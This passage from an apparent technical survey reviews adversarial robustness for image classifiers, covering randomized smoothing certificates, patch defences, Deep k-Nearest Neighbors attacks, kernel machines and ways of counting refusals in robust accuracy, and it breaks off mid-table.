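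These guarantees don't give much protection against the usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, which allows ℓ2 changes of up to about 1.74. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, the classifier with σ = 1.0 certified 7.32% of images, and the version with two votes certified 8.83%.

### Recent accuracy and refusal figures

Better denoising and training have raised certified accuracy a good deal since 2019. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on the images that the diffusion model cleans worst. The table compares their ImageNet results with those from 2019, and each result uses the best σ for its radius.

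| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues (%) | Hedayatnia and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 64 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 40 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 29 |

The newer figures come from only 100 images, so the 74% could be off by almost nine points either way. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher numbers, including 76.1% on CIFAR-10 for ℓ1 changes of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But its method calculates the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the network around each input, which can overstate the winner's share. Unless someone also bounds the approximation's error, the result is an estimate rather than a certificate, and an auditor cannot confirm it by recounting votes.

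Certified accuracy counts both refusals and errors as failures, so the share of refused inputs is hard to work out. The results from Sun and colleagues at radius 0 set an upper limit on refusals of 13.4% for σ = 0.25, 26.5% for 0.5 and 52.0% for 1.0. The true shares may be much lower, since some of the images counted as failures were mislabelled rather than refused.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports refusals separately for language models that detect attacks in network traffic. With σ = 0.25, ordinary smoothing refused 44–68% of inputs on one data set. Noise that matched the expected threat cut the rate to 8–14%. These figures may not carry over to photographs, but they show that the choice of noise can determine whether a certified system answers most of its inputs.

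*Robust Privacy* (2026) argues that anyone who reports certified radii should report refusals too, because leaving them out overstates the guarantee.

### Adding noise to the weights

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add noise to the network's weights as well as to the input. Each vote then comes from a slightly different network looking at a slightly different copy. Their certified radius is

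σ√(−2 ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)),

where p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.51, compared with 0.64 from the standard formula. The standard theorem also allows the voter itself to be random, provided that its randomness is independent of the input noise, as it is here. An auditor could therefore apply the standard formula to the same votes and certify the larger radius.

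Jin and colleagues instead bound the error on new inputs under attack. Their theorem says this error is at most the error on the training set, counting narrow wins as errors, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. This term and the theorem's radius both depend on the weights' spectral norms, which measure the most each layer can stretch its input. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it does not give an error rate for a particular system.

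Jin and colleagues suggest a training method that penalises large spectral norms. It lengthened training by 0.5% to 3.3% in three tests and modestly improved certified robustness on all four image collections they tried. They warn that their results are not comparable with those for standard smoothing.

### Votes over parts of an image

A sticker on a stop sign may change a few pixels completely, which makes its ℓ2 size too large for the certificates above. Against such patches, the system can classify one part of the image at a time and count each prediction as a vote. If the patch can overlap at most Δ of these parts, it can remove at most Δ votes from the winning class and add at most Δ to another. A lead of more than 2Δ votes therefore guarantees that the patch cannot change the winner, whatever it contains and wherever it is.

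*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses vertical bands as views. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it has 32 bands, including those that wrap around the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands that are 4 pixels wide, so the guarantee requires a lead of more than 2 × 8 = 16 votes. Suppose 22 bands vote "truck", 5 vote "car" and 5 give no label. The lead is 17, and the worst possible patch changes the vote to 14–13, so "truck" still wins. If the vote had started at 20–6, the same patch could change it to 12–14 and produce the wrong label.

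The system can count every view, so this certificate has no sampling error. However, each vote is based on only a small part of the image. Square blocks of 4 by 4 pixels would give 1,024 views, of which the patch could touch 64, so the winner would need a lead of only about an eighth of the votes, instead of the half needed with bands. But a block contains 16 pixels and a band contains 128, and Levine and Feizi found that bands certified more images overall. Against patches of 5 by 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, their method reached 57.58% certified accuracy and 83.82% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42, it reached 13.9% certified accuracy and 44.6% clean accuracy.

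*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) improved the individual votes by using transformers, which classify mostly blank images better than the usual image networks do. Voting still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In an ImageNet comparison in *MRCert* (2026), a voting defence had roughly 10% lower clean accuracy than a method that covers parts of the image with masks. It certified 6.9% fewer images against 16-pixel patches but 1.7% more against 32-pixel ones.

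*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows how much certification can depend on the way the network is trained. The defence masks different parts of a sign and checks whether the labels agree. With an ordinarily trained network, it certified 4.8% of 2,000 test images. Training the network on masked signs raised this to 60.0% without changing the rule for combining the labels.

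### A checkable count of opaque votes

An auditor can check most of a smoothed decision without reading any weights. They can run the network on fresh noisy copies of the input, count the votes, recalculate p and confirm that the system should have answered. The owner's settings also determine the minimum certified radius. If the owner requires p to be at least 0.9 and sets σ to 0.5, every answer has a certified radius of at least 0.64.

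An auditor can learn much less from these votes than from those of nearest neighbours, which are past cases the auditor can look up. In randomised smoothing, each vote is a network's label for a noisy copy of the image, and even a thousand votes do not show which features the network used. Votes over bands are slightly more informative, because the auditor can see which parts of the image supported the label. With either method, the auditor learns how large a change is safe, but not why the network chose the label.

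A label can be wrong even when its certified radius is large. If a network labels 99% of the noisy copies of a wolf "dog", the system will certify "dog" with the same radius as for a real dog with the same share of votes. The certificate then guarantees that the label will stay "dog" under any change to the image smaller than that radius.

Researchers can apply smoothing to explanations too. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on a method that takes a separate vote for each pixel and gives no answer for a pixel unless the winning share is above a set threshold. Such a vote can certify that a map of the important pixels will stay the same under small changes to the image. An auditor cannot tell from the certificate whether those pixels are a good reason for the label, since a map that highlighted the snow behind the wolf could receive the same one.

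## Attack experiments on nearest-neighbour classifiers

The margin theorem covers an input only if it lies clearly closer to past cases of its own class than to any others. Many photographs do not meet this condition when compared pixel by pixel. Attack experiments measure what happens to these photographs, and to classifiers that find neighbours by comparing a neural network's features instead of pixels.

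### One neighbour against adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss tested 1-NN on 135 two-class problems, such as telling dogs from frogs. They took 45 pairs of classes from each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures). They compared 1-NN with TRADES, an adversarial training method from 2019. At each training step, TRADES searches within the perturbation budget for altered images that change the network's output as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the originals correctly and gives the altered versions the same output.

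They ran TRADES with its recommended settings, then tuned it by trying 600 combinations of settings for the CIFAR-10 problems. In their timing test, TRADES took about two hours to train on one pair of classes, while 1-NN took a third of a second to prepare.

The table gives average percentages for the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs. The network figures under attack are upper limits from attack experiments, while Hagai and Weiss report exact calculations for 1-NN.

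| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | Under ℓ2 attack, 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 75.11 | 58.76 | 52.96 |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.24 | 58.51 | 14.07 |
| TRADES, tuned | 92.71 | 73.36 | 27.87 |
| TRADES, trained on both attacks | 94.36 | 72.58 | 28.62 |
| Ordinary training | 86.02 | 32.49 | 13.49 |

On clean images, 1-NN is about 20 percentage points less accurate than TRADES with recommended settings. Under ℓ∞ attack, the two are level, but tuning TRADES puts it almost 15 points ahead. Under ℓ2 attack, 1-NN is 25 points ahead of the tuned TRADES.

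Hagai and Weiss average the two attack columns, which gives 55.84% for 1-NN and 50.60% for tuned TRADES, and conclude that 1-NN is more robust overall. The average understates 1-NN's lead against an attacker who may use either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 budget. Every change that the ℓ∞ budget allows is also within the ℓ2 budget, so the ℓ2 column alone gives the accuracy against that attacker.

However, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right on 50% of these test images under any attack. Under ℓ2 attack, 1-NN scores only three points above that, and every network in the table scores below 50%. The ℓ2 result is therefore better evidence that the networks fail at this budget than that 1-NN succeeds.

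The bottom row is also odd because the ordinarily trained networks have lower clean accuracy than the adversarially trained ones, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The ordinarily trained networks may have been poorly trained, which would make them a weak baseline.

On the other two collections, tuned TRADES again did better under ℓ∞ attack and 1-NN did better under ℓ2 attack, but the MNIST figures contain an error. For 1-NN, Hagai and Weiss report 79.40% under ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 and 85.42% under ℓ2 changes of 8.4. The ℓ2 budget allows every change that the ℓ∞ budget allows, so accuracy under it cannot be higher on the same images. The 85.42% is probably much too high, because Voráček and Hein's exact calculation for 1-NN on all ten digits gave only 47.3% at a smaller ℓ2 budget of 1.58. The CIFAR-10 figures pass this check, though that does not confirm them.

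### Whether the ℓ2 budget is fair

Hagai and Weiss set the ℓ2 budget to the ℓ2 norm of the largest change that the ℓ∞ budget allows. They describe these attacks as only slightly different from those used in TRADES training, and they checked by eye that the altered images kept their category.

The difference is larger than that description suggests, because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change in a few colour values. With a budget of 1.74, the attacker can move three values across their whole range, or 75 values by a fifth of it, which is more than six times the ℓ∞ limit. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, less than a third of what Hagai and Weiss allow.

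This is a fair test of security if the true labels really stay the same, because an attacker has no reason to keep to the distance measure that a defender trained with. As a comparison of two methods, it favours 1-NN, since most versions of TRADES were never trained on changes of this kind. Hagai and Weiss tried to correct for this by training one version on both attacks, but its ℓ2 accuracy was less than a percentage point above that of the tuned version. A network could have scored 50% by always giving the same label, so this training clearly failed and doesn't show how well a network could do at this budget. A test at a budget of 0.5 would have been more informative.

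They also compared 1-NN with 69 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences under a standard set of attacks. All 69 were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, some with millions of extra images. 1-NN was more robust than almost all of them against ℓ2 changes of 1.74, but not against the ℓ∞ changes they were trained for. *Auto-ART* (2026) also finds that the measured robustness of defended models depends heavily on the choice of distance. It reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten RobustBench models when it takes the worst result over several distances.

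The leaderboard has since improved. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attack now has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is slightly above the 73.36% of tuned TRADES. The leaderboard task is also harder, because it uses all ten classes and guessing would score only 10%. The ten most robust models average 93.65% on clean images, about six points below the best undefended model.

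Hagai and Weiss do not recommend 1-NN on pixels for classifying images, since it is far less accurate than the best networks. Other researchers had already tried looking for neighbours among the features inside a neural network.

### How Deep k-Nearest Neighbors works

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list. An adversarial example looks like its true class at the start and gets the wrong label at the end, so its neighbours must change class somewhere along the way. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed to detect this by looking up the neighbours at every layer:

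1. Train a network in the usual way and store every layer's output for each training example.
2. For a new input, find the 75 training examples with the most similar outputs at each layer.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. A high count means that the training data give the label little support.
4. Make the same count for a few hundred held-out examples, using their true labels.
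5. For each possible label, work out the share of held-out examples whose count is at least as high as the new input's. Give the label with the largest share. That share is the credibility of the answer.

Suppose a network has four layers and the classifier finds 75 neighbours in each, so an input has 300 neighbours. For a clean picture of a 6, 290 of them might be 6s and ten might be 5s, so the count of neighbours that disagree with the label "6" is ten. If 600 of 750 held-out images have a count of ten or more, the credibility is 0.8. Suppose an attacker then alters the picture so that the first layer's 75 neighbours are still 6s, but the other 225 are 5s. The classifier answers "5", and 75 neighbours disagree with that label. If only 30 held-out images have a count of 75 or more, the credibility is 0.04.

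The classifier can refuse to answer when credibility is below a threshold that a person can interpret. At a threshold of 0.1, it answers only if at least a tenth of the held-out examples had support no stronger than the input's.

Papernot and McDaniel also define confidence as one minus the second-largest share. The two scores can differ sharply. If someone submits a letter to a classifier trained on digits, the neighbours may be spread over many digits, so that every label has a share near zero. Confidence is then high because the second-largest share is near zero, and credibility is low because the chosen label's share is also near zero. When Papernot and McDaniel showed their digit classifier images of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's own probability for its chosen label averaged 33%.

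### The results of 2018

Adding the neighbour search hardly changed clean accuracy. It went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

Papernot and McDaniel then made adversarial examples against the network alone and tested the combined classifier on them. Each table cell gives the accuracy in per cent for the network alone, then for the network with neighbours.

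| Data | Single-step attack | Repeated-step attack | Smallest-change attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1 → 54.9 | 0.7 → 16.8 | 0.7 → 94.4 |
| House numbers | 9.3 → 28.6 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 4.7 → 80.5 |
| Traffic signs | 12.3 → 22.3 | 6.5 → 13.6 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

The largest gains were against an attack that searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. Its images had fewer neighbours with the network's wrong label than images from the other attacks did, which probably explains why using the neighbours so often restored the right label. Under the repeated-step attack, most labels were still wrong, but most of the wrong answers had low credibility.

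None of these attacks took the neighbours into account, so Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, which made the first layer's output resemble that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and on 70.0% of house numbers with a budget of 0.1. They did not consider the 70.0% a failure of the defence, because the successful images looked ambiguous to a person or clearly showed a different digit. If so, many of those images were not adversarial examples, since their true label had changed.

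### An attack aimed at the neighbours

The adaptive attack of 2018 tried to imitate one particular image, which was stricter than necessary because an attacker only needs enough votes from any examples of the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the classifier for MNIST and attacked the votes at all layers together. Their attacker knew the training set, the network, the held-out examples and every setting, all of which an owner would reveal by publishing a transparent classifier in full.

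The table compares the two attacks. The last two columns are averages for the images that fooled the classifier, except in the first row, which covers unaltered images.

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) | ℓ2 size of the change | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83 | – | 0.66 |
| 2018 attack, ℓ∞ budget 0.2 | 88.91 | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| 2019 attack, ℓ∞ budget 0.2 | 17.44 | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| 2018 attack, similar ℓ2 size | 50.04 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
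| 2019 attack, similar ℓ2 size | 0.59 | 3.38 | 0.38 |

At the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, accuracy was 88.91% under the earlier attack and 17.44% under the new one, so most of the robustness reported in 2018 was due to a weak attack. When Sitawarin and Wagner raised the budget to 0.3, accuracy fell to zero. They note that a few altered 4s could pass for 9s, so the true label of some of the new images may also have changed. They found this mostly with ℓ2 attacks, while the ℓ∞ changes were usually spread over the whole image without altering what it showed.

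The credibility score still detected many of these attacks. Most of the ℓ∞ adversarial examples scored below 0.1, while about 55% of clean images scored above 0.9. But rejecting images that scored below 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, a large loss on a data set where simple classifiers exceed 95%. This threshold also accepted 28% of the adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. At a budget of 0.3, the attacker would therefore get a wrong label accepted for roughly two images in five and force a refusal on the others.

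These figures probably overstate the defence's strength, because the attack was not designed to raise credibility. With a larger ℓ2 budget, it still raised average credibility to 0.38. Sitawarin and Wagner nevertheless consider credibility a better warning than the network's own probabilities.

In the same year they proposed their own defence in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), which applies k-NN to a network's intermediate outputs. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) studies attacks that look for the smallest changes that fool such classifiers. With many neighbours, finding the smallest change exactly is impractical even on pixels, so any claim that these classifiers are robust depends on how good the best known attack is.

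### Whether the neighbours warned the user

Sitawarin and Wagner show the five nearest neighbours at each of four layers for a handwritten 6. Before the attack, all 20 neighbours are 6s. After a successful attack, most are 5s. The first layer's neighbours are still mainly 6s, but almost all of the last layer's are 5s.

A user who saw all four layers would therefore have reason to be suspicious, but one who saw only the last layer would see near-unanimous support for the wrong answer, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the vote went from 6–1 to 0–7.

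An interface that shows neighbours only from the predicted class would give no warning of an attack, because it can never show neighbours with other labels. Papernot and McDaniel used such a display to explain why an image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball". The ten nearest training images from that class, compared at the last hidden layer, all showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours became tennis players, which helped them to see that the ball had probably influenced the original label.

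Checking the first layer does not fully protect the classifier either, because an attacker can target that layer too, as the 2018 attack did. This may require more visible changes to the image, but the only evidence for that is the appearance of the images Papernot and McDaniel show.

The list of neighbours can also change when the label does not. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana, 2025) defines a robustness radius for the list, which is the largest change to an input that leaves its k nearest neighbours the same. A tiny change can replace the last neighbour on the list with the next-nearest stored example if the two are almost equally far from the input. Suppose k is 7, the seventh-nearest example is 3.00 away in feature space and the eighth is 3.01 away. A change that moves the features by just over 0.005 can then swap them.

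The label stays the same if both examples belong to the same class, but the auditor sees a different precedent. Someone who wanted to hide an awkward precedent might be able to keep it off the list without changing the decision.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a different way to retrieve neighbours. For each query, they retrain the network slightly so that adding a small patch sends the query to a dummy class. They add the same patch to the stored examples and rank the examples by how strongly they respond to it. Their proof that the resulting ranking is more stable assumes a large margin for the query and a limit on how much the retrained network can amplify changes. Their experiments use random noise, which is much easier to withstand than an attack. The method also has a drawback for auditing, because the neighbours come from a retrained network rather than the one that made the decision.

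### Labels from the nearest class centre

Most networks end with a layer that calculates a weighted sum of the features for each class and chooses the class with the highest sum. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces this layer with a prototype classifier, which gives each class one centre in feature space and labels an input by the nearest centre. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the prototype version kept high accuracy under small ℓ∞ attacks that made the standard version's accuracy collapse.

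Wang attributes this to distances being less sensitive than weighted sums to small changes in the features. In a network trained on ImageNet, an input's features are almost perpendicular to the weights of the wrong classes (90.01° on average), so the weighted sums for those classes are close to zero. A small change in the features can alter such a sum by a large proportion. The distance to a class centre is rarely near zero, so the same change alters it by a smaller proportion.

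This explanation is not convincing. The label depends on which score is highest, not on the relative change in each score. If one class scores 10 and another goes from 0.01 to 0.02, the second score doubles but the label stays the same.

A standard linear final layer can also express a nearest-centre rule. Write z for the input's features and w for a class centre. The squared distance between them is ‖z‖² − 2z·w + ‖w‖², and the first term is the same for every class. The nearest centre is therefore the one with the highest value of z·w − ‖w‖²/2, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With centres at (2, 0) and (0, 4), for example, comparing distances gives the same label as comparing 2z₁ − 2 with 4z₂ − 8. A standard final layer can compute both sums, so any extra robustness in a network with fixed class centres must come from training having produced different features or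 weights.

The classifier that Wang recommends averages each class's features twice, once over the training data and once over the current batch of inputs, which it groups by the labels that a standard final layer predicts. A learned formula combines the two sets of averages into the final prototypes. Wang added this classifier to networks that other researchers had already trained adversarially, kept their weights fixed, and trained only the classifier on adversarial examples.

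| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +1.6 to +5.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | +0.4 to +1.8 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | +1.5 to +2.7 |

The strongest CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. These figures come from Wang's own tests, not from a leaderboard. Part of the gain may come from the added training on adversarial examples, which the original networks did not receive.

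Small changes to an input can make the batch averages jump, which disrupts gradient-based attacks and can make a weak defence look strong. An early version of the classifier that used only the batch averages turned out to have no real robustness. Wang therefore attacked two smoother substitutes for the classifier, added an attack that needs no gradients, and reported the lowest accuracy.

This classifier is harder for an auditor to follow than its distance rule suggests, because the prototypes depend on the other images in the batch. The same photograph could get different labels in different batches, so the auditor would need to keep the whole batch to check a decision.

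### Letting every training example vote

A kernel machine's score for a class is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples, Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ). Here K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the input x and training example xᵢ, and αᵢ is a weight found by training. With the Laplacian kernel, similarity is e^(−distance/σ). If σ is 2, an example at distance 2 has a similarity of 0.37 and one at distance 10 has a similarity of less than 0.01. An auditor can list the examples that contributed most to the score, but the weights may be negative and do not correspond to anything in an individual training example.

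In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared kernel machines with neural networks, mainly on small greyscale images of clothing, digits and Japanese characters. The kernel machines withstood attacks better than ordinarily trained networks, by up to 40 percentage points with ten classes and up to 70 with two. On the Japanese characters, with an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, one kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy, while the two adversarially trained networks kept 28.0% and 20.1%. That budget is a hard test for the networks, whose training budget in the comparison on clothing images was only 8/255.

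Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest change needed to fool each model on 388 clothing images that every model had labelled correctly. The median change was larger for the kernel machine than for either adversarially trained network. These estimates come from attacks, which can miss smaller changes, so the true minimums may be lower.

Yadav and colleagues ran only limited tests on photographs, with mixed results. On house numbers, a kernel machine that also learns features outperformed every other model. On CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat a simple fully connected network on four of five random pairs of classes, by up to 4%. A small convolutional network, the usual type for images, did about as well as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attack and better under ℓ∞ attack.

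The experiments include another case where a model seemed more robust than it was. A common shortcut replaces the kernel with random features to save time when there are many training examples. With the Laplacian kernel, this version resisted white-box attacks well, but a black-box attack that only queried the model reduced its accuracy substantially. An attacker with more information should not do worse, so the white-box attacks must have overestimated the model's robustness. Yadav and colleagues found no such problem with the full kernel machines. They acknowledge that their main attacks were tuned for neural networks and might overestimate the robustness of other models, although they think this is unlikely.

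### The rule or the features

Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked ordinary k-NN on MNIST pixels, which allows an approximate comparison of neighbour voting with and without a network. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, k-NN on pixels kept 85.14% accuracy, while k-NN on the network's layers kept 17.44%. Under ℓ2 attack, the changes that fooled the pixel version had an average size of 6.57, about three times the 2.16 for the layered version. Both versions classify by a vote of nearby examples and are equally easy to explain. The main difference is that a network can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the features.

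The comparison is imperfect because the layered version uses several sets of neighbours and a different measure of similarity, and the ℓ∞ attack may have suited it better than it suited k-NN on pixels. Still, these differences alone seem unlikely to explain a gap of almost 68 points.

Most of the evidence suggests that feature learning makes kernel machines less robust. Yadav and colleagues tested a kernel machine that repeatedly reweights pixels according to how strongly they affect its output. Reweighting can raise clean accuracy, but more rounds lowered robustness in their tests with the Laplacian kernel. The version without feature learning was clearly more robust on the Japanese characters and one set of handwritten digits. The exception was the photographs of house numbers, where feature learning added 20 percentage points of accuracy to a kernel machine that was already robust.

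Training matters even when the features and the form of the rule stay the same. On the Japanese characters at 40/255, the kernel machine that kept 73.4% accuracy used a Gaussian kernel and weights trained with a logistic loss, the one most networks use. A machine with the same type of kernel but a squared-error loss kept only 12.5%. Yadav and colleagues tuned the kernel's width separately for each, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. But an auditor who read only the formula could not tell which of the two was robust. The robustness of the certified prototype classifiers also depended on the training objective.

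Wang's ImageNet experiments keep the features fixed and change the classification rule. One adversarially trained network had 58.3% robust accuracy with its standard final layer. The plain distance rule, which is the most readable option, lowered this to 55.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 76.5%. The full method with mixed prototypes raised robust accuracy to 60.6%. Changing the rule therefore moved robust accuracy by about three points at most, and nearly all of the robustness came from the adversarially trained features, which an auditor cannot read. On CIFAR-100, the plain rule improved another network by 4.6% under one attack.

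## What rejection costs in accuracy and coverage

One classifier of handwritten digits has a robust accuracy of 95.8% if refusing an altered image counts as a success, and at most 0.4% if it counts as an error. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports both figures for the same network and attack budget. Anyone comparing classifiers that can refuse inputs therefore needs to know how the testers counted refusals.

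### Three ways to count refusals

The table covers 1,000 invented inputs. It gives the classifier's response to each unaltered input and the worst response an attacker can get within the budget, counting a wrong label as worse than a refusal. For inputs on which the attacker can't get a wrong label, the last column gives the smallest change that forces a refusal, as a share of the budget.

| Inputs | Response to the unaltered input | Worst response within the budget | Smallest change that forces a refusal |
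|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | correct | correct | none does |
| 150 | correct | refusal | 50% |
| 100 | correct | refusal | 5% |
| 120 | correct | wrong label | – |
| 50 | refusal | refusal | 0% |
| 30 | refusal | wrong label | – |
| 50 | wrong label | wrong label | – |

Before any attack, the classifier answers 920 inputs and gets 870 right, so its coverage is 92% and its selective accuracy 94.6%. Its robust accuracy depends on the count:

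1. If every refusal is an error, only the first 500 inputs are successes, and robust accuracy is 50%.
2. If only refusals of unaltered inputs are errors, the next two groups are successes too, and robust accuracy is 75%.
3. If refusals of slightly altered inputs are also errors, say for changes up to a tenth of the budget, the group of 100 drops out and robust accuracy is 65%.

The first count suits a system with no fallback, such as a car that must react to a sign within a second. The second suits an owner who is willing to reject any altered input, and Tramèr uses it in his theorems about detectors. The third suits intermediate cases, where a rejection is tolerable but should not be easy to cause.

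### A price for refusing small changes

Chen and colleagues object that under the second count, rejecting an altered input is never an error, however small the alteration. Their example is CCAT, a defence from 2020 that rejects an input when the network's confidence is low. On handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% by the second count. But for 99.3% of the images, some change no larger than 0.02 led to rejection.

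Their alternative is a rejection loss, a function that sets the penalty for refusing an input according to how much the attacker has changed it. A wrong label always carries a penalty of 1. Refusing an unaltered input also carries a penalty of 1, which may fall, but never rise, as the change grows. The reasoning is that a classifier should be able to label a barely altered input, while refusal may be the best it can do with a heavily altered one.

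The step loss for rejecting a changed input is 1 if the change uses up to a share α₀ of the budget ε, and 0 if it uses more. The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ for a change of size r, where the tester chooses the exponent t. If the change uses a quarter of the budget, the ramp loss is 0.75 when t is 1, about 0.56 when t is 2 and about 0.32 when t is 4.

The attacker picks the change that gives the classifier the highest loss on each input, and the total robust loss is the average of these losses over all inputs. In the invented table with t = 2, the loss is 1 for each of the 200 inputs that can get a wrong label and the 50 that the classifier refuses unaltered. It is 0.95², or about 0.90, for each of the 100 inputs that the classifier refuses after a change of 5% of the budget, and 0.25 for each of the 150 that it refuses only after a change of 50%. The losses add up to about 378, so the total robust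 loss is 0.378.

A tester may not know what refusals will cost the eventual user. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a whole curve. For each share α between 0 and 1, the robust error s(α) is the share of inputs for which at least one of two things is true:

- some change up to αε leads to a refusal or a wrong label
- some change up to ε leads to a wrong label

At α = 0 this is the second count, and at α = 1 it is the first. The invented classifier has a robust error of 25% at α = 0, 35% at 0.1 and 50% at 1. Anyone who later settles on a loss can calculate the total from the curve. For a step loss it is simply s(α₀), and for a ramp loss it is

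t ∫₀¹ s(α)(1 − α)^(t−1) dα,

which is a weighted average of the curve. With t = 1 it is the area under the curve, and larger values of t give more weight to small changes.

The loss depends on r, the distance an input has been moved. A tester knows this distance, but nobody knows it when the classifier is in use, so the loss is a tool for testing. It also does not depend on what the input shows, although refusing a stop sign may do more harm than refusing a parking sign. Chen and colleagues leave losses that depend on the input to later work.

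### Refusing near the boundary

Their defence modifies a classifier that always answers so that it rejects any input closer than δε to its decision boundary, where δ is between 0 and 1. Tramèr's second construction is the case δ = ½.

Suppose the attacker's budget is 8 and δ is ¼, so the classifier refuses inputs within 2 of the boundary. If it never refused, an attacker could push a correctly labelled input that is 7 from the boundary across it and get a wrong label. Because it does refuse, the attacker must push the input at least 2 past the boundary, a total change of at least 9, which is more than the budget. But a change of just over 5 is enough to force a refusal.

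A wider refusal zone protects more inputs from wrong labels but makes refusals easier to force. If an input is 5 from the boundary and δ = ¼, a wrong label may be only 7 away, which is within the attacker's reach. With δ = ½, any wrong label is at least 9 away and out of reach, but a change of just over 1 makes the classifier refuse. Chen and colleagues prove, for two classes, that the robust error at α is at most the always-answering classifier's robust error at a budget of (α + δ)ε or (1 − δ)ε, whichever is larger. They also show that no rule can improve on this bound for every data set.

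The width of the refusal zone is a setting that a person can understand, but not every classifier can apply it exactly. For 1-NN with ℓ2 distance, a computer can calculate the distance to the boundary. For neural networks, Chen and colleagues use a gradient search for a nearby image with a different label, and the system refuses if the search finds one. The search can miss such an image, so their theorem does not guarantee the results of the system they tested.

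The method needs no special training, because it adds the search at prediction time to a network trained by ordinary adversarial training or by TRADES. The search radius was chosen on 1,000 held-out images so that the system refused about 5% of the unaltered photographs, or 1% of the unaltered handwritten digits, that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. For CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.0055, or about 1.4 levels on the 0–255 colour scale. Each decision takes ten search steps, so it needs many times the computation of a single prediction.

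### Measurements on CIFAR-10

The table gives percentages of all images, so it shows the loss of correct answers. The second column multiplies Chen and colleagues' selective accuracy by coverage. The third uses the second way of counting refusals, and the fourth also counts refusals of images changed by up to 1.6/255 as errors.

| Method | Refused, unaltered | Correct, unaltered | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 8/255, small-change refusals as errors | Robust at 16/255 |
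|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, always answers | 0 | 84.8 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 10.8 |
| Same, refuses at low confidence | 13.0 | 78.8 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 10.5 |
| Same, refuses near the boundary | 9.6 | 80.5 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 17.1 |
| TRADES, always answers | 0 | 82.1 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 15.2 |
| TRADES, refuses near the boundary | 9.6 | 78.0 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 21.9 |
| CCAT | 9.1 | 84.7 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 8.8 |

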